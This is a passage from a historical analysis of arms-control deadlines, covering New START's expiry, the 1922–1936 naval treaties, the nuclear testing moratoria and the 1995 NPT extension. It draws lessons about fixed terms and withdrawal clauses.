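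The United States did not accept. President Donald Trump said he wanted a better treaty, and his administration wanted China to take part. Two days after New START expired, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides discussed a new agreement.

Those talks seem to have made no progress. Six months after the expiry, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good") that the two countries were holding no dialogue. Its source said that Russia saw no point in making further proposals. In late September, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that talks should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time, according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should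 Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts, which may be a small opportunity for negotiation. But Trump said China wanted the United States to give up 2,000 weapons in return for China stopping its build-up, and that this would be hard for him. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that the leaders gave no timetable and that Putin said their declaration set no ambitious goals.

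Either country could exceed the old limits most quickly by uploading, or putting stored warheads back on existing missiles and bombers. Independent analysts estimate that each country could roughly double its deployed warheads this way. Bombers could take more weapons within days or weeks, but uploading all the missiles could take years.

The United States began preparing before New START expired. To comply with the treaty, the navy had disabled four missile tubes on each of its 14 ballistic missile submarines. In July 2025 Congress set aside $62 million to convert tubes so the submarines could carry more missiles, but barred the navy from committing the money before 1 March 2026, just after the limits ended. These preparations were legal under the treaty and are a small example of an overhang.

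Russia has used such preparations to blame the United States for the treaty's end. In July its UN envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, told a state news agency that Washington had declared itself ready to use its "breakaway nuclear capability", which probably refers to the stored warheads. His remark, reported in Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear Capability* (2026), is better evidence of Russia's position than of American intentions.

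Analysts can count silos and submarines in satellite images, but not the warheads inside a missile's nose cone. Without inspections, outsiders would struggle to tell whether Russia was keeping its promise to stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

### A lasting system or a broken chain?

One way to read this history is that the two countries built a system of limits entirely out of temporary agreements, and it lasted nearly 54 years, from May 1972 to February 2026. The limits also became more useful. The first agreement allowed the number of warheads to grow, while New START capped them at 1,550 and let inspectors verify compliance.

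Binding limits on strategic offensive weapons were in force for only about 36 of those 54 years. For another nine years, from 1977 to 1986, the two countries mostly relied on promises. Between late 1986 and the end of 1994, the United States no longer observed the SALT limits and START I was not yet in force. Despite common claims, the gap that began in 2026 was therefore not the first in over 50 years.

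The other explanation, that the agreements lasted only while relations were good enough, seems to fit only some of the evidence. Messmer dates the decline to the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002. The invasion of Afghanistan stopped SALT II from entering into force, and the war in Ukraine ended the last dialogue between Washington and Moscow on strategic weapons. But relations were terrible in 1983, when both countries were still keeping to most of the SALT limits. They were also poor in 2021, when the two governments extended New START within two weeks of a new US president taking office.

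Relations alone therefore don't explain why the limits outlasted some deadlines but not others. In 1977 and 2009 the two countries were already negotiating a successor, and in 2021 they had a simple extension procedure, but in February 2026 they had neither. These are only a few deadlines, and governments that want to keep a limit are also more likely to be negotiating, so the talks may have been more a sign of restraint than a cause of it.

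China also made the 2026 deadline different from the one in 1977. Its arsenal, which New START did not limit, roughly doubled between 2020 and 2025, according to the estimate Messmer gives. In 1977 each government could keep its promise by watching one rival, but the United States now has to consider both Russia and China, and a Russian promise to stay at 1,550 warheads does not limit China's arsenal.

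## What happened when the naval treaties of 1922 to 1936 ran out?

The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited up to five countries instead of two, and the later ones had rules for what to do if a country outside the treaty built more. The limits on total fleet size ended on 31 December 1936. Within a year, Japan had started the first of the two largest battleships ever built.

### The treaty of 1922

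After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning much bigger battle fleets. They met with France and Italy in Washington in November 1921, and the five countries signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922. The treaty capped each country's total tonnage of aircraft carriers and of capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster battlecruisers (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, added caps on smaller ships for the three largest navies.

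| Maximum total tons | Capital ships (1922) | Aircraft carriers (1922) | Heavy cruisers (1930) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 180,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 | 146,800 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 108,400 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | no cap |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | no cap |

The 1922 treaty fixed the American, British and Japanese battle fleets at a ratio of 5:5:3. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The treaty limited most other warships to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but countries could build as many of these as they liked.

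The treaty also stopped nearly all battleship building for ten years from November 1921, a halt often called the naval holiday. Britain could still build two new ships, and France and Italy could start replacements in 1927.

Japan's naval planners doubted that 60% of American tonnage would be enough. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's history of the treaties, Japan accepted the ratio only when the United States and Britain agreed to limit their bases and fortifications in the Pacific. An American fleet would then have had to cross the ocean without well-equipped bases on the way, which made Japan's smaller fleet more useful.

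Article XXIII of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty allowed any of the five member countries to end the treaty for all of them by giving two years' notice. The earliest it could end was 31 December 1936, which required notice by the end of 1934.

The 1922 treaty had a minimum term of just under 15 years from signature. Japan gave notice two years before that term ended, not at the end of a "24-year period", as Finke writes. Finke also cites the treaty's relative success as a reason to leave a withdrawal clause out of an AI agreement, provided no outside country could develop frontier AI. But Article XXIII let any one government end the limits for everyone, which made it more powerful than an ordinary withdrawal clause.

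### Rivalry moved to cruisers

After the 1922 treaty capped battleships, navies turned to building cruisers, much as the nuclear powers later added warheads when their launchers were capped. Admirals wanted cruisers of 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, the largest the treaty allowed. The three biggest navies tried to limit cruisers at Geneva in 1927 but failed, partly because Britain insisted on having more than anyone else.

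They succeeded in London in 1930, when the Depression had made every government keen to save money. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* (text at NavWeaps) extended the halt in battleship building to the end of 1936, with exceptions for France and Italy. It allowed the United States 18 heavy cruisers, Britain 15 and Japan 12.

Japan's navy had demanded tonnage in smaller warships equal to 70% of America's. It got almost that overall, but only 60% in heavy cruisers. To make this easier for Japan to accept, the United States agreed to build its last few heavy cruisers slowly, so that Japan's ratio in that class would still be about 72% in 1935 and would drop later.

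France and Italy did not accept the new caps, so the other three included an escalator clause, Article 21. It let each of them exceed a limit if it decided for itself that shipbuilding by an outside country threatened its security, and the other two could then add ships in proportion. In 1936 all three used this clause and a related one to keep ships beyond the caps, according to the U.S. State Department's *Retention of naval tonnage*.

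Nearly all of the 1930 treaty, unlike the 1922 one, would expire on 31 December 1936 even if nobody gave notice. The parties had to meet in 1935 to negotiate a replacement.

The treaty caused a fierce dispute in Tokyo. Opposition had been growing inside the navy throughout the 1920s, especially on the Naval General Staff, as Asada (1993) shows in *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty*. Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi needed the emperor's help to overrule the naval staff. Six weeks after he won final approval for the treaty, a gunman shot him, and he died months later. Opponents then gradually pushed the treaty's supporters out of influential navy posts.

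### Japan gave notice

By late 1934 Japan was demanding a "common upper limit", the same maximum for all three large navies. On 29 December, two days before the cut-off, it gave notice to end the 1922 treaty. If it had waited until January, the treaty would have continued into 1937.

*The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* states that Japan's government wanted to abolish the ratio system but had no intention of enlarging its navy. Japan had asked the other countries to give notice jointly, but none had agreed.

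Joseph Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, had written two days earlier that Japan would "under no circumstances invite a race in naval armaments". The armed forces already took about 47% of Japan's budget, and Grew reasonably doubted that the country could afford to match the American fleet. In *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* (1934), he wrongly predicted that Japan would compromise once the United States had built all the ships the treaties allowed.

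The last conference opened in London in December 1935. The chief American delegate, Norman Davis, argued in *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State* that equal fleets would not make countries equally secure, because some had longer distances to cover and more territory to defend. A Japanese navy as large as the American one would be far stronger in its own waters. Davis instead proposed that every country make proportional cuts, and the Japanese delegation walked out on 15 January 1936.

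Britain, France and the United States signed a weaker treaty that March, to run until the end of 1942. It limited the size and guns of each ship but not the total size of any fleet. In *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* (1936), Davis told the Senate that not only Japan but every naval power at the conference except Britain and the United States had refused to continue the limits on total fleet size.

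### What the countries built

The United States had kept its navy well below the treaty limits for years. In 1934 Congress approved more than 100 ships and more than 1,000 aircraft, to be built over eight years, so Japan's relative strength would fall even if both countries kept to the treaties.

According to *Imperial Japanese Navy (IJN)*, Japan's 1937 programme included two battleships, two large aircraft carriers and 18 destroyers, and its new ships cost about 807 million yen. The British naval journalist Hector Bywater wrote in *Japanese Navy* that it was the largest construction programme Japan had approved since 1920–21.

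The two battleships, *Yamato* and *Musashi*, each displaced about 64,000 tons and carried 18.1-inch guns. Together they would have used about two-fifths of Japan's old allowance for capital ships. Warship Projects' *Yamato class genesis* (2018) traces their design to the early 1930s, when the treaties barred Japan from building them. The treaties did not prohibit drawing up plans, so this design work was an overhang.

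Britain also prepared in advance. It started building two 35,000-ton battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day the treaties allowed it to, and the United States started building one that October.

Some of this building would have happened even if the 1922 treaty had continued. It let countries replace capital ships after 20 years, and by 1937 many had reached that age. The long halt had postponed their replacement, so a lot of building was due at once. The clearest sign of a new race was the size of the Japanese ships, nearly twice the old limit.

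### How the battleship limit rose to 45,000 tons

The 1936 treaty had two ways to loosen its limits if outsiders refused to join, according to the text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*. Under one, the 14-inch limit on battleship guns would rise to 16 inches if any of the five signatories of the 1922 treaty had not accepted it by April 1937. Japan objected to limiting the type of ship without limiting the number, as US Secretary of State Cordell Hull (1937) reported in *The Secretary of State to the Minister in Switzerland (Wilson)*. Japan did not accept the 14-inch limit, so it rose to 16.

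Ship size was harder to regulate because Japan kept its plans secret. Under Article 25, the parties could exceed the 35,000-ton limit if an outsider authorised, built or acquired a larger battleship, but they first had to notify one another and consult for three months. *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* (1936) reports foreign naval attachés' view that Japan might build a battleship of up to 50,000 tons, and British information that it was testing 18-inch guns.

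In February 1938 Britain, France and the United States asked Japan for assurances that it was keeping to the limits. Britain warned that it would treat silence as proof that Japan was exceeding them. Japan refused to give any information and replied that its refusal proved nothing.

Hull admitted privately that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship, which made it hard to justify using Article 25. But he argued in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* (1938) that Japan's secrecy itself affected American security. The United States and Britain invoked Article 25 within weeks.

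They then had to decide how far to raise the limit. The United States at first wanted no limit. Britain thought even a high limit was better than none, and France feared that without one the European navies would start an arms race, as the American ambassador in London reported in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State*. Hull eventually offered a choice between a limit of 45,000 tons and no limit.

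The three countries agreed on 45,000 tons on 30 June 1938. The head of the British navy department told Parliament that Britain would stay at 40,000 for the time being and had signed a similar agreement with Germany, according to Hansard (1938), the official record of debates.

The suspicions about Japan were correct, but the estimates were too low. *Yamato*, under construction since November 1937, was about 19,000 tons over even the new limit. The higher limit therefore did little to match Japan, though it preserved some restraint among the countries that had signed. The clause also let an outsider loosen everyone's limits just by refusing to answer questions, which was a serious weakness. The 1942 end date never mattered much, because war broke out in Europe in 1939 and the treaty let countries at war suspend their obligations.

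### Why did the limits collapse?

The end date explains when the limits ended better than it explains why. The 1922 treaty would have continued if nobody had acted, so Japan had to decide to end it. The fixed expiry of the 1930 treaty probably did more harm, because the cruiser limits would lapse without a new agreement and supporters in Tokyo had to defend the treaties again only five years after a fight they had barely won.

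Japan objected to the fixed ratio, as a rising power might, but it was not strong enough to win parity by building. The National Interest's *71,000 Tons of Total Terror* points out that Britain could easily outbuild Japan, and that the United States could outbuild both together. The treaties protected Japan from a race it could not win. Its navy's demand rose from a 70% ratio to full equality in about four years, far faster than Japanese industry could have caught up with America's. Japan's fear of falling behind as the Americans built up to their treaty limits may have mattered as much as its growing strength.

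Politics seems to explain more of Japan's withdrawal, because Japan had accepted lower ratios in 1922 and 1930. Fatton (2017), in *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan’s 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, argues that leaving made strategic sense for the navy as an institution, but that the government should have put diplomacy first. It didn't because civilian control of the armed forces was weak. Prime Minister Hamaguchi had overruled the naval staff in 1930, but after his death the army seized Manchuria, Japan left the League of Nations, and the navy's supporters of arms control lost their influence.

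Politics had changed elsewhere too. In 1930 governments cut naval spending to help their economies, but by the mid-1930s many saw building warships as a way to boost growth. American and British leaders were also confident of winning a naval arms race, so they put less effort into the last conference than they had in 1930.

### Would a treaty without an end date have held Japan?

Naval limits with no end date probably would not have restrained Japan for long. The League of Nations had no end date, yet Japan gave notice in 1933 that it was leaving. The Nine-Power Treaty, which came out of the same Washington conference as the naval limits, promised to respect China's independence and territory. It had no end date or exit clause, and Japan violated it by invading China.

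A permanent version of the 1922 treaty would still have given Japan a way out if the treaty had kept Article XXII. That article let a country suspend its obligations during a war that it thought affected its naval defence, and Japan was at war with China from July 1937, about six months after the real treaty ended.

The best argument for a permanent treaty is that Japan's navy would have had to persuade the government to break or suspend it, instead of giving notice under its terms. This might have helped the moderates for a year or two, especially if no conference had been scheduled for 1935. But Japan's naval leaders already disliked accepting 60% of the British and American limits for 15 years, and they would have fought much harder against accepting it forever. Japan might never have signed, and then there would not have been even 15 years of limits.

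## Why did one pause in nuclear testing collapse and another last?

The nuclear powers have twice stopped test explosions without a treaty requiring it. The first pause lasted less than three years and ended in the largest burst of testing in history. The second began in the early 1990s, and the United States, Russia and Britain have not openly tested a weapon since. The comparison is unusually close because both pauses involved the same activity and most of the same countries.

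### The pause of 1958

By the late 1950s, people in many countries feared radioactive fallout from tests in the open air. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 of these tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests, which put pressure on the United States to do the same.

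Scientists from both sides met in Geneva that summer to work out whether they could monitor a ban. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The next day President Dwight Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from the start of talks on a permanent ban, as long as the Soviet Union did not resume.

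All three countries rushed to test before the talks opened on 31 October 1958, and the Soviet Union kept testing for a few days afterwards. Eisenhower announced in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) that this released the United States from its offer, but that it would hold back from testing "for the time being". The Soviet tests then stopped.

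These are the numbers of tests in each year, from the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*:

| | 1957 | 1958 | 1959 | 1960 | 1961 | 1962 | 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 32 | 77 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 96 | 47 |
| Soviet Union | 16 | 34 | 0 | 0 | 59 | 79 | 0 |
| Britain | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| France | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 55 | 116 | 0 | 3 | 71 | 178 | 50 |

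The talks soon got stuck on inspections. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the site of any suspicious tremor, and the Soviet Union wanted a veto over the visits. In January 1959 the Americans made agreement harder by announcing new data suggesting that many more earthquakes looked like explosions than the Geneva scientists had thought. The US Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but its work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for several years.

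The United States extended its one-year halt by two months, to the end of 1959. Time magazine reported that the Soviet Union replied that it would not test until another country did, so the United States would take the blame if it went first. On 29 December, Eisenhower said the moratorium would expire in two days, after which the United States would be "free to resume" testing. His reasons, given in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), were that no agreement was in sight and that Soviet experts had refused to discuss detection seriously. He promised to give notice before any test.

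Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union tested for 20 months after the end date, although neither had a fixed commitment to the other. In spring 1960 they came close to a treaty that would have banned all but small underground tests, with a further moratorium on those. Then the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May, and the chance of a deal at that month's summit disappeared.

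### How the Soviet Union resumed

In July 1961, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that testing would resume. Only Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of Soviet hydrogen bombs, openly objected, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. He argued that new tests would achieve little technically and damage international security.

Moscow radio announced the decision to resume testing at the end of August, and the first bomb went off 49 hours later. On 30 October a Soviet aircraft dropped a bomb of about 50 megatons over the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya. It was the most powerful bomb ever built (Wellerstein 2021, *An unearthly spectacle*), with more than 3,000 times the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

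President Kennedy (1962) told Americans that the Soviet Union had tested more than 40 weapons in two months after preparing secretly for "many months". Less than two months passed between Khrushchev's July meeting and the first explosion, so either the work had started before the meeting or Kennedy was exaggerating. Either way, a series that large was clearly planned in advance. The United States had dismantled much of its testing equipment. It carried out some underground tests from mid-September but did not test in the atmosphere until the following spring.

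The Soviet preparations broke no promise, because the two sides had agreed to stop only test explosions. Eisenhower had said publicly that American weapons research would continue. Both countries therefore came out of the pause with an overhang of untested designs.

The three powers carried out 246 tests in the four years from 1959 to 1962. At the 1957 rate of 55 a year, they would have carried out 220. The pause therefore seems to have postponed tests more than it prevented them. This comparison is rough, because testing had been growing quickly before the pause and might have risen well above 55 a year without it. The 1962 total was also high partly because both governments expected a ban on atmospheric tests and wanted to finish theirs before it took effect.

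### Did the failed pause produce the 1963 treaty?

On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water and has no end date. They signed it less than two years after the pause collapsed, which might suggest that the pause helped bring it about.

The talks that began with the pause did produce the basic idea of a partial ban. In April 1959, when the two sides couldn't agree on how to monitor underground tests, Eisenhower proposed banning only tests in the atmosphere. The collapse also put Kennedy off informal promises. In January 1963 he postponed tests in Nevada to help new negotiations, but said in *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* (1963) that the United States had "no intention of again accepting an indefinite moratorium".

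But the Soviet Union rejected the atmospheric ban in 1959 and kept rejecting it until late spring 1963. Burr and Montford explain its change of mind mostly by later events. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 had frightened both governments, Kennedy and Khrushchev had been corresponding privately, and a conciliatory speech by Kennedy in June 1963 impressed Khrushchev. Both leaders also hoped to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. Kennedy worried mainly about China, and Khrushchev about West Germany. Each side had also just finished a huge series of atmospheric tests, which probably made such testing easier to give up.

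The pause helped by getting the talks started, but there is little evidence that its collapse helped. The two countries still could not agree on a full ban because they disagreed over the number of inspections. The Soviet Union would accept two or three a year, while the United States wanted eight to ten, though Kennedy might have settled for five or six.

The treaty greatly reduced fallout but not the number of tests, which moved underground. Of the 2,056 nuclear tests up to 2017, more than 1,450 came after 1963.

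### The second pause

The Soviet Union carried out its last test in October 1990. A year later President Mikhail Gorbachev announced a one-year halt, which Russia continued after the Soviet Union broke up. France suspended its tests in April 1992.

That autumn the US Congress added a testing halt to a spending bill, and President George H. W. Bush signed the bill despite objecting to the halt. The law stopped American tests for nine months and then allowed up to 15 more, mainly to check that weapons were safe and reliable. It banned all tests after 30 September 1996 "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025).

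The nine months ended in July 1993, and the United States carried out none of the 15 tests it was allowed. That month, President Bill Clinton extended the halt until September 1994. He later extended it until September 1995, and then until a treaty banning all tests took effect.

| | United States | Soviet Union/Russia | Britain | France | China | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
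| 1991 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1992 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1993 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1994 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1995 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 1996 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1997 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1998 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

China never joined the early pause, and France broke its own in 1995 under a new president, Jacques Chirac. France conducted six tests to check a new warhead and collect data for computer simulations, then stopped for good. The United States, Russia and Britain did not resume testing in response. In 1961, by contrast, the United States resumed testing within about two weeks of the first new Soviet test.

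The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996. It bans nuclear explosions of any size, but it takes effect only after 44 named countries have ratified it. Nine of them are missing:

- India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.
- The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. The US Senate voted against the treaty in 1999 by 51 to 48.
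- Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

Support elsewhere is almost universal, and a 179th country had ratified by September 2026, according to Kommersant.

India and Pakistan tested in May 1998. Since then only North Korea is definitely known to have tested, six times between 2006 and 2017.

The Indian tests also met the termination condition that Congress had written into the 1992 law, so the legal ban on American testing lapsed. The United States still did not resume testing, and for more than 28 years its moratorium has depended on each president's policy.

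### What followed the order of October 2025

On 29 October 2025 President Trump wrote on social media that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Rusten (2026) notes in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* that President Putin had just announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and torpedo. Those were tests of delivery systems and involved no nuclear explosion.

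When reporters asked Trump whether his order to start nuclear testing meant underground explosions, he said they would "find out very soon", according to Fortune (2025). Within days his energy secretary, Chris Wright, whose department would carry out any test, said the order did not include such explosions, as McKenzie (2025) reported in *Trump Order to ‘Start’ Nuclear Testing Raises Questions for DOE*. Putin told his military to prepare options for testing, but his spokesman said Russia would test only if the United States did. The United States also voted for the first time against the yearly UN resolution supporting the test-ban treaty. No other country opposed it, and 168 voted in favour.

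The dispute then shifted to whether other countries were already cheating. In February 2026 a senior State Department official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of conducting a secret test on 22 June 2020 and of preparing for more tests with yields of hundreds of tons (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). He said China had hidden the test by decoupling, or setting off the bomb in a large underground chamber to weaken the tremor. China called this an outright lie.

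The treaty's monitoring organisation, CTBTO (2026), had recorded two very small tremors that day, 12 seconds apart. Its network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb. Both tremors were far below that, so it could not tell what had caused them. Inspections on the ground might, and they are the best way to settle the argument between the United States and China. But the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force, which cannot happen until both countries ratify it.

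The United States has also accused Russia for years of experiments that release a small amount of nuclear energy. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30: Reinforcing the Norm Against Testing* (2026), its director, Daryl Kimball, said in October 2026 that nobody had independently confirmed the new accusations and that no state was openly violating the treaty. He also called the challenges to the moratorium unprecedented. On 30 September, the NNSA, the US agency in charge of warheads, had set off a large underground chemical explosion in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). In mid-November, the head of the CTBTO was still warning that a return to testing could start a "domino effect", Sputnik reported.

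The order has therefore not led to an openly declared nuclear explosion by any country, though it has made the American commitment much less certain.

### Why the second pause lasted

Two cases can't separate the effects of five or six differences, but the order of events rules out some of the simpler explanations.

The Soviet Union announced on the radio that it would resume testing, so the first pause did not fail because of undetected cheating. Poor monitoring contributed indirectly, by preventing the treaty that was supposed to replace the pause. Monitoring is much better now than it was in 1958, but the second pause began years before the later treaty's monitoring network existed.

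The first pause collapsed during a crisis over Berlin, and the second began as the Cold War ended, so political relations may help explain both events. But good relations can't be what keeps the second pause going, because it has continued through the war in Ukraine and the expiry of New START.

The 1992 law probably explains why the United States stopped testing when it did, since the president opposed it. None of the three countries backed the first pause with a law. The 1992 law can't explain American restraint after 1998, when its ban no longer applied.

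The military value of testing explains the difference better. In 1958 weapons were still improving quickly, and a panel led by the physicist Hans Bethe advised Eisenhower that the United States should be ahead in nearly every size of weapon by the end of the year. A lasting halt would have kept the Soviet Union behind, and Khrushchev's military was pressing him to end the halt. The Pentagon and the American weapons laboratories were also pushing for more tests. By the end of 1992 the United States had carried out 1,030 tests and the Soviet Union 715, and both were cutting their arsenals. Rusten argues that these two countries now have the most to lose if everyone resumes testing, because others would catch up.

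China has conducted only 45 tests and has more to gain from testing again, so its restraint is harder to explain this way. Rusten thinks China is very unlikely to resume testing before the United States or Russia does. Part of the reason may be that no major power wants to be blamed for resuming first, but that was also true in 1960, and Khrushchev still resumed testing in 1961.

Substitutes have further reduced the value of testing. Sakharov suggested replacing tests with computer calculations during the first Soviet halt, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023), but the computers of the time were too weak. In 1993 Clinton ordered the stockpile stewardship programme, which maintains American warheads using computer models and subcritical experiments. The nuclear material in these experiments never starts a self-sustaining chain reaction, and the United States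 had carried out 34 of them by May 2024. Its energy and defence secretaries have certified every year since 1996 that they see no technical or military need for explosive tests.

The programme is expensive. NNSA asked for $4.2 billion for its research side in 2026. But it means a president who keeps the pause gives up very little militarily. The programme came after the American halt, so it did not cause the halt, but it took away the main argument for ending it.

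The 1963 treaty also supports this explanation. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted it on conditions that included continued underground testing, which left another way to develop weapons. France stopped testing for good once it had data for its simulations. During the 1958 pause, which collapsed, weapon designers had no comparable alternative.

Substitutes for nuclear tests also make a pause harder to verify. The United States, Russia and China all still do weapons work at their old test sites, and from outside it is hard to tell a permitted experiment from a very small explosion. The sites also keep a return to testing possible. The United States would need two to three years to prepare a full underground test but only six to ten months for a simple one, according to the Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 29 No. 41*.

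## What did deadlines do in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Iran nuclear deal?

An American president acting alone could extend the nuclear testing halt of the 1990s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Iran nuclear deal needed agreement among several governments, which bargained hard over how long the limits should last. The treaty became permanent in 1995, as its first term was ending. The Iran deal collapsed before its first limit was due to expire.

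### Why some countries refused a permanent treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), signed in 1968, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

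The United States and the Soviet Union proposed a treaty of unlimited duration in their 1967 draft. Italy's delegate objected that "it is not the lot of man to pledge eternity", according to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Forty-First Meeting* (1967). He compared a permanent treaty to an iron corset that might burst as the world changed. Italy proposed a fixed term, after which the treaty would renew automatically for every country that had not given six months' notice that it would leave.

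*The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History* (Nielsen and Simpson, 2004) explains that Italy and West Germany feared NATO might dissolve and wanted to keep open the possibility of a shared European nuclear force. Both countries also disliked giving up nuclear weapons forever when the countries that had them were not promising to disarm.

The compromise is in Article X. Its first paragraph allows a party to withdraw with three months' notice. Its second paragraph required a conference 25 years after the treaty took effect to decide whether the treaty would continue "indefinitely" or for "an additional fixed period or periods". A decision by a majority of the parties would bind all of them.

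In 1995, members could not choose to end the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although extending it for a single fixed period would have set a final date. In the US-Soviet treaties, either side could block a longer extension by refusing to agree, but a government that wanted a shorter extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty could only vote against a longer one or leave.

### How the 1995 conference decided

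By 1995 the treaty had 178 parties, so a decision needed the support of at least 90. Most supporters of a permanent treaty were Western or Eastern European countries. Many developing countries in the Non-Aligned Movement preferred a series of 25-year periods.

Du Preez (2026), who was a South African delegate, describes in *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference* two ways that extending the treaty for a series of periods could work. Under the "red light" version, the treaty would end when a period ran out unless a majority voted to continue. Under the "green light" version, it would continue unless a majority voted to stop.

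The deadline gave the countries without nuclear weapons some leverage, and the nuclear powers made several concessions shortly before the conference opened on 17 April. Britain announced it would withdraw its free-fall nuclear bombs by the end of 1998, and Britain and France stopped asking for exceptions to a future test ban, according to the Acronym Institute's *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995). The United States had already dropped its demand for a right to leave the test ban after ten years. Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided over the conference, writes in UNIDIR's *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT* (2023) that he considered American support for a test ban crucial.

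The nuclear powers also lobbied hard. Many non-aligned governments wanted a secret ballot to protect themselves from pressure, while Western and Eastern European governments wanted an open one. The conference never settled this dispute.

South Africa, which had dismantled its small arsenal before joining the treaty in 1991, proposed a compromise. It supported making the treaty permanent, but asked for a set of disarmament principles and stronger reviews to measure progress against them. Dhanapala based the final agreement on this proposal.

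Canada meanwhile collected signatures for a permanent extension. Rauf (2020), in *25 Years After the Indefinite Extension of The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, recalls sitting in the hall as a Canadian delegate with 111 signed declarations in his briefcase. If other countries had tried to block the extension, Canada would have called for a vote.

On 11 May, Dhanapala announced that a majority clearly supported indefinite extension, so no vote was needed. Nobody objected, and the conference adopted the extension. Malaysia said immediately afterwards that there had been no consensus and that a secret ballot would have gone differently, according to the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995).

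Du Preez also doubts that a permanent extension would have won a vote. Many delegations told him they had signed Canada's list without instructions from their governments. Two campaign groups, relying on delegations' statements, counted only 63 to 73 delegations in favour of an unconditional permanent extension, and about 92 others that were undecided or favoured another proposal. The extension would probably still have passed in an open vote, because at least 22 governments would have had to publicly go back on their signed declarations to defeat it. But the margin might have been embarrassingly small for a treaty that depends on wide support.

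### What the other members got in return

The conference adopted the extension together with two other decisions and a resolution, which Kimball and Rydell (2020), in *The NPT in 1995*, describe as a package deal:

- The first decision strengthened the reviews held every five years, so that they would set future goals as well as assess the past.
- The second set out principles and goals, including a test-ban treaty by 1996, talks on ending the production of nuclear material for weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce arsenals.
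- The resolution called for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. Arab states had insisted on this because Israel, which is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, had not joined the treaty.

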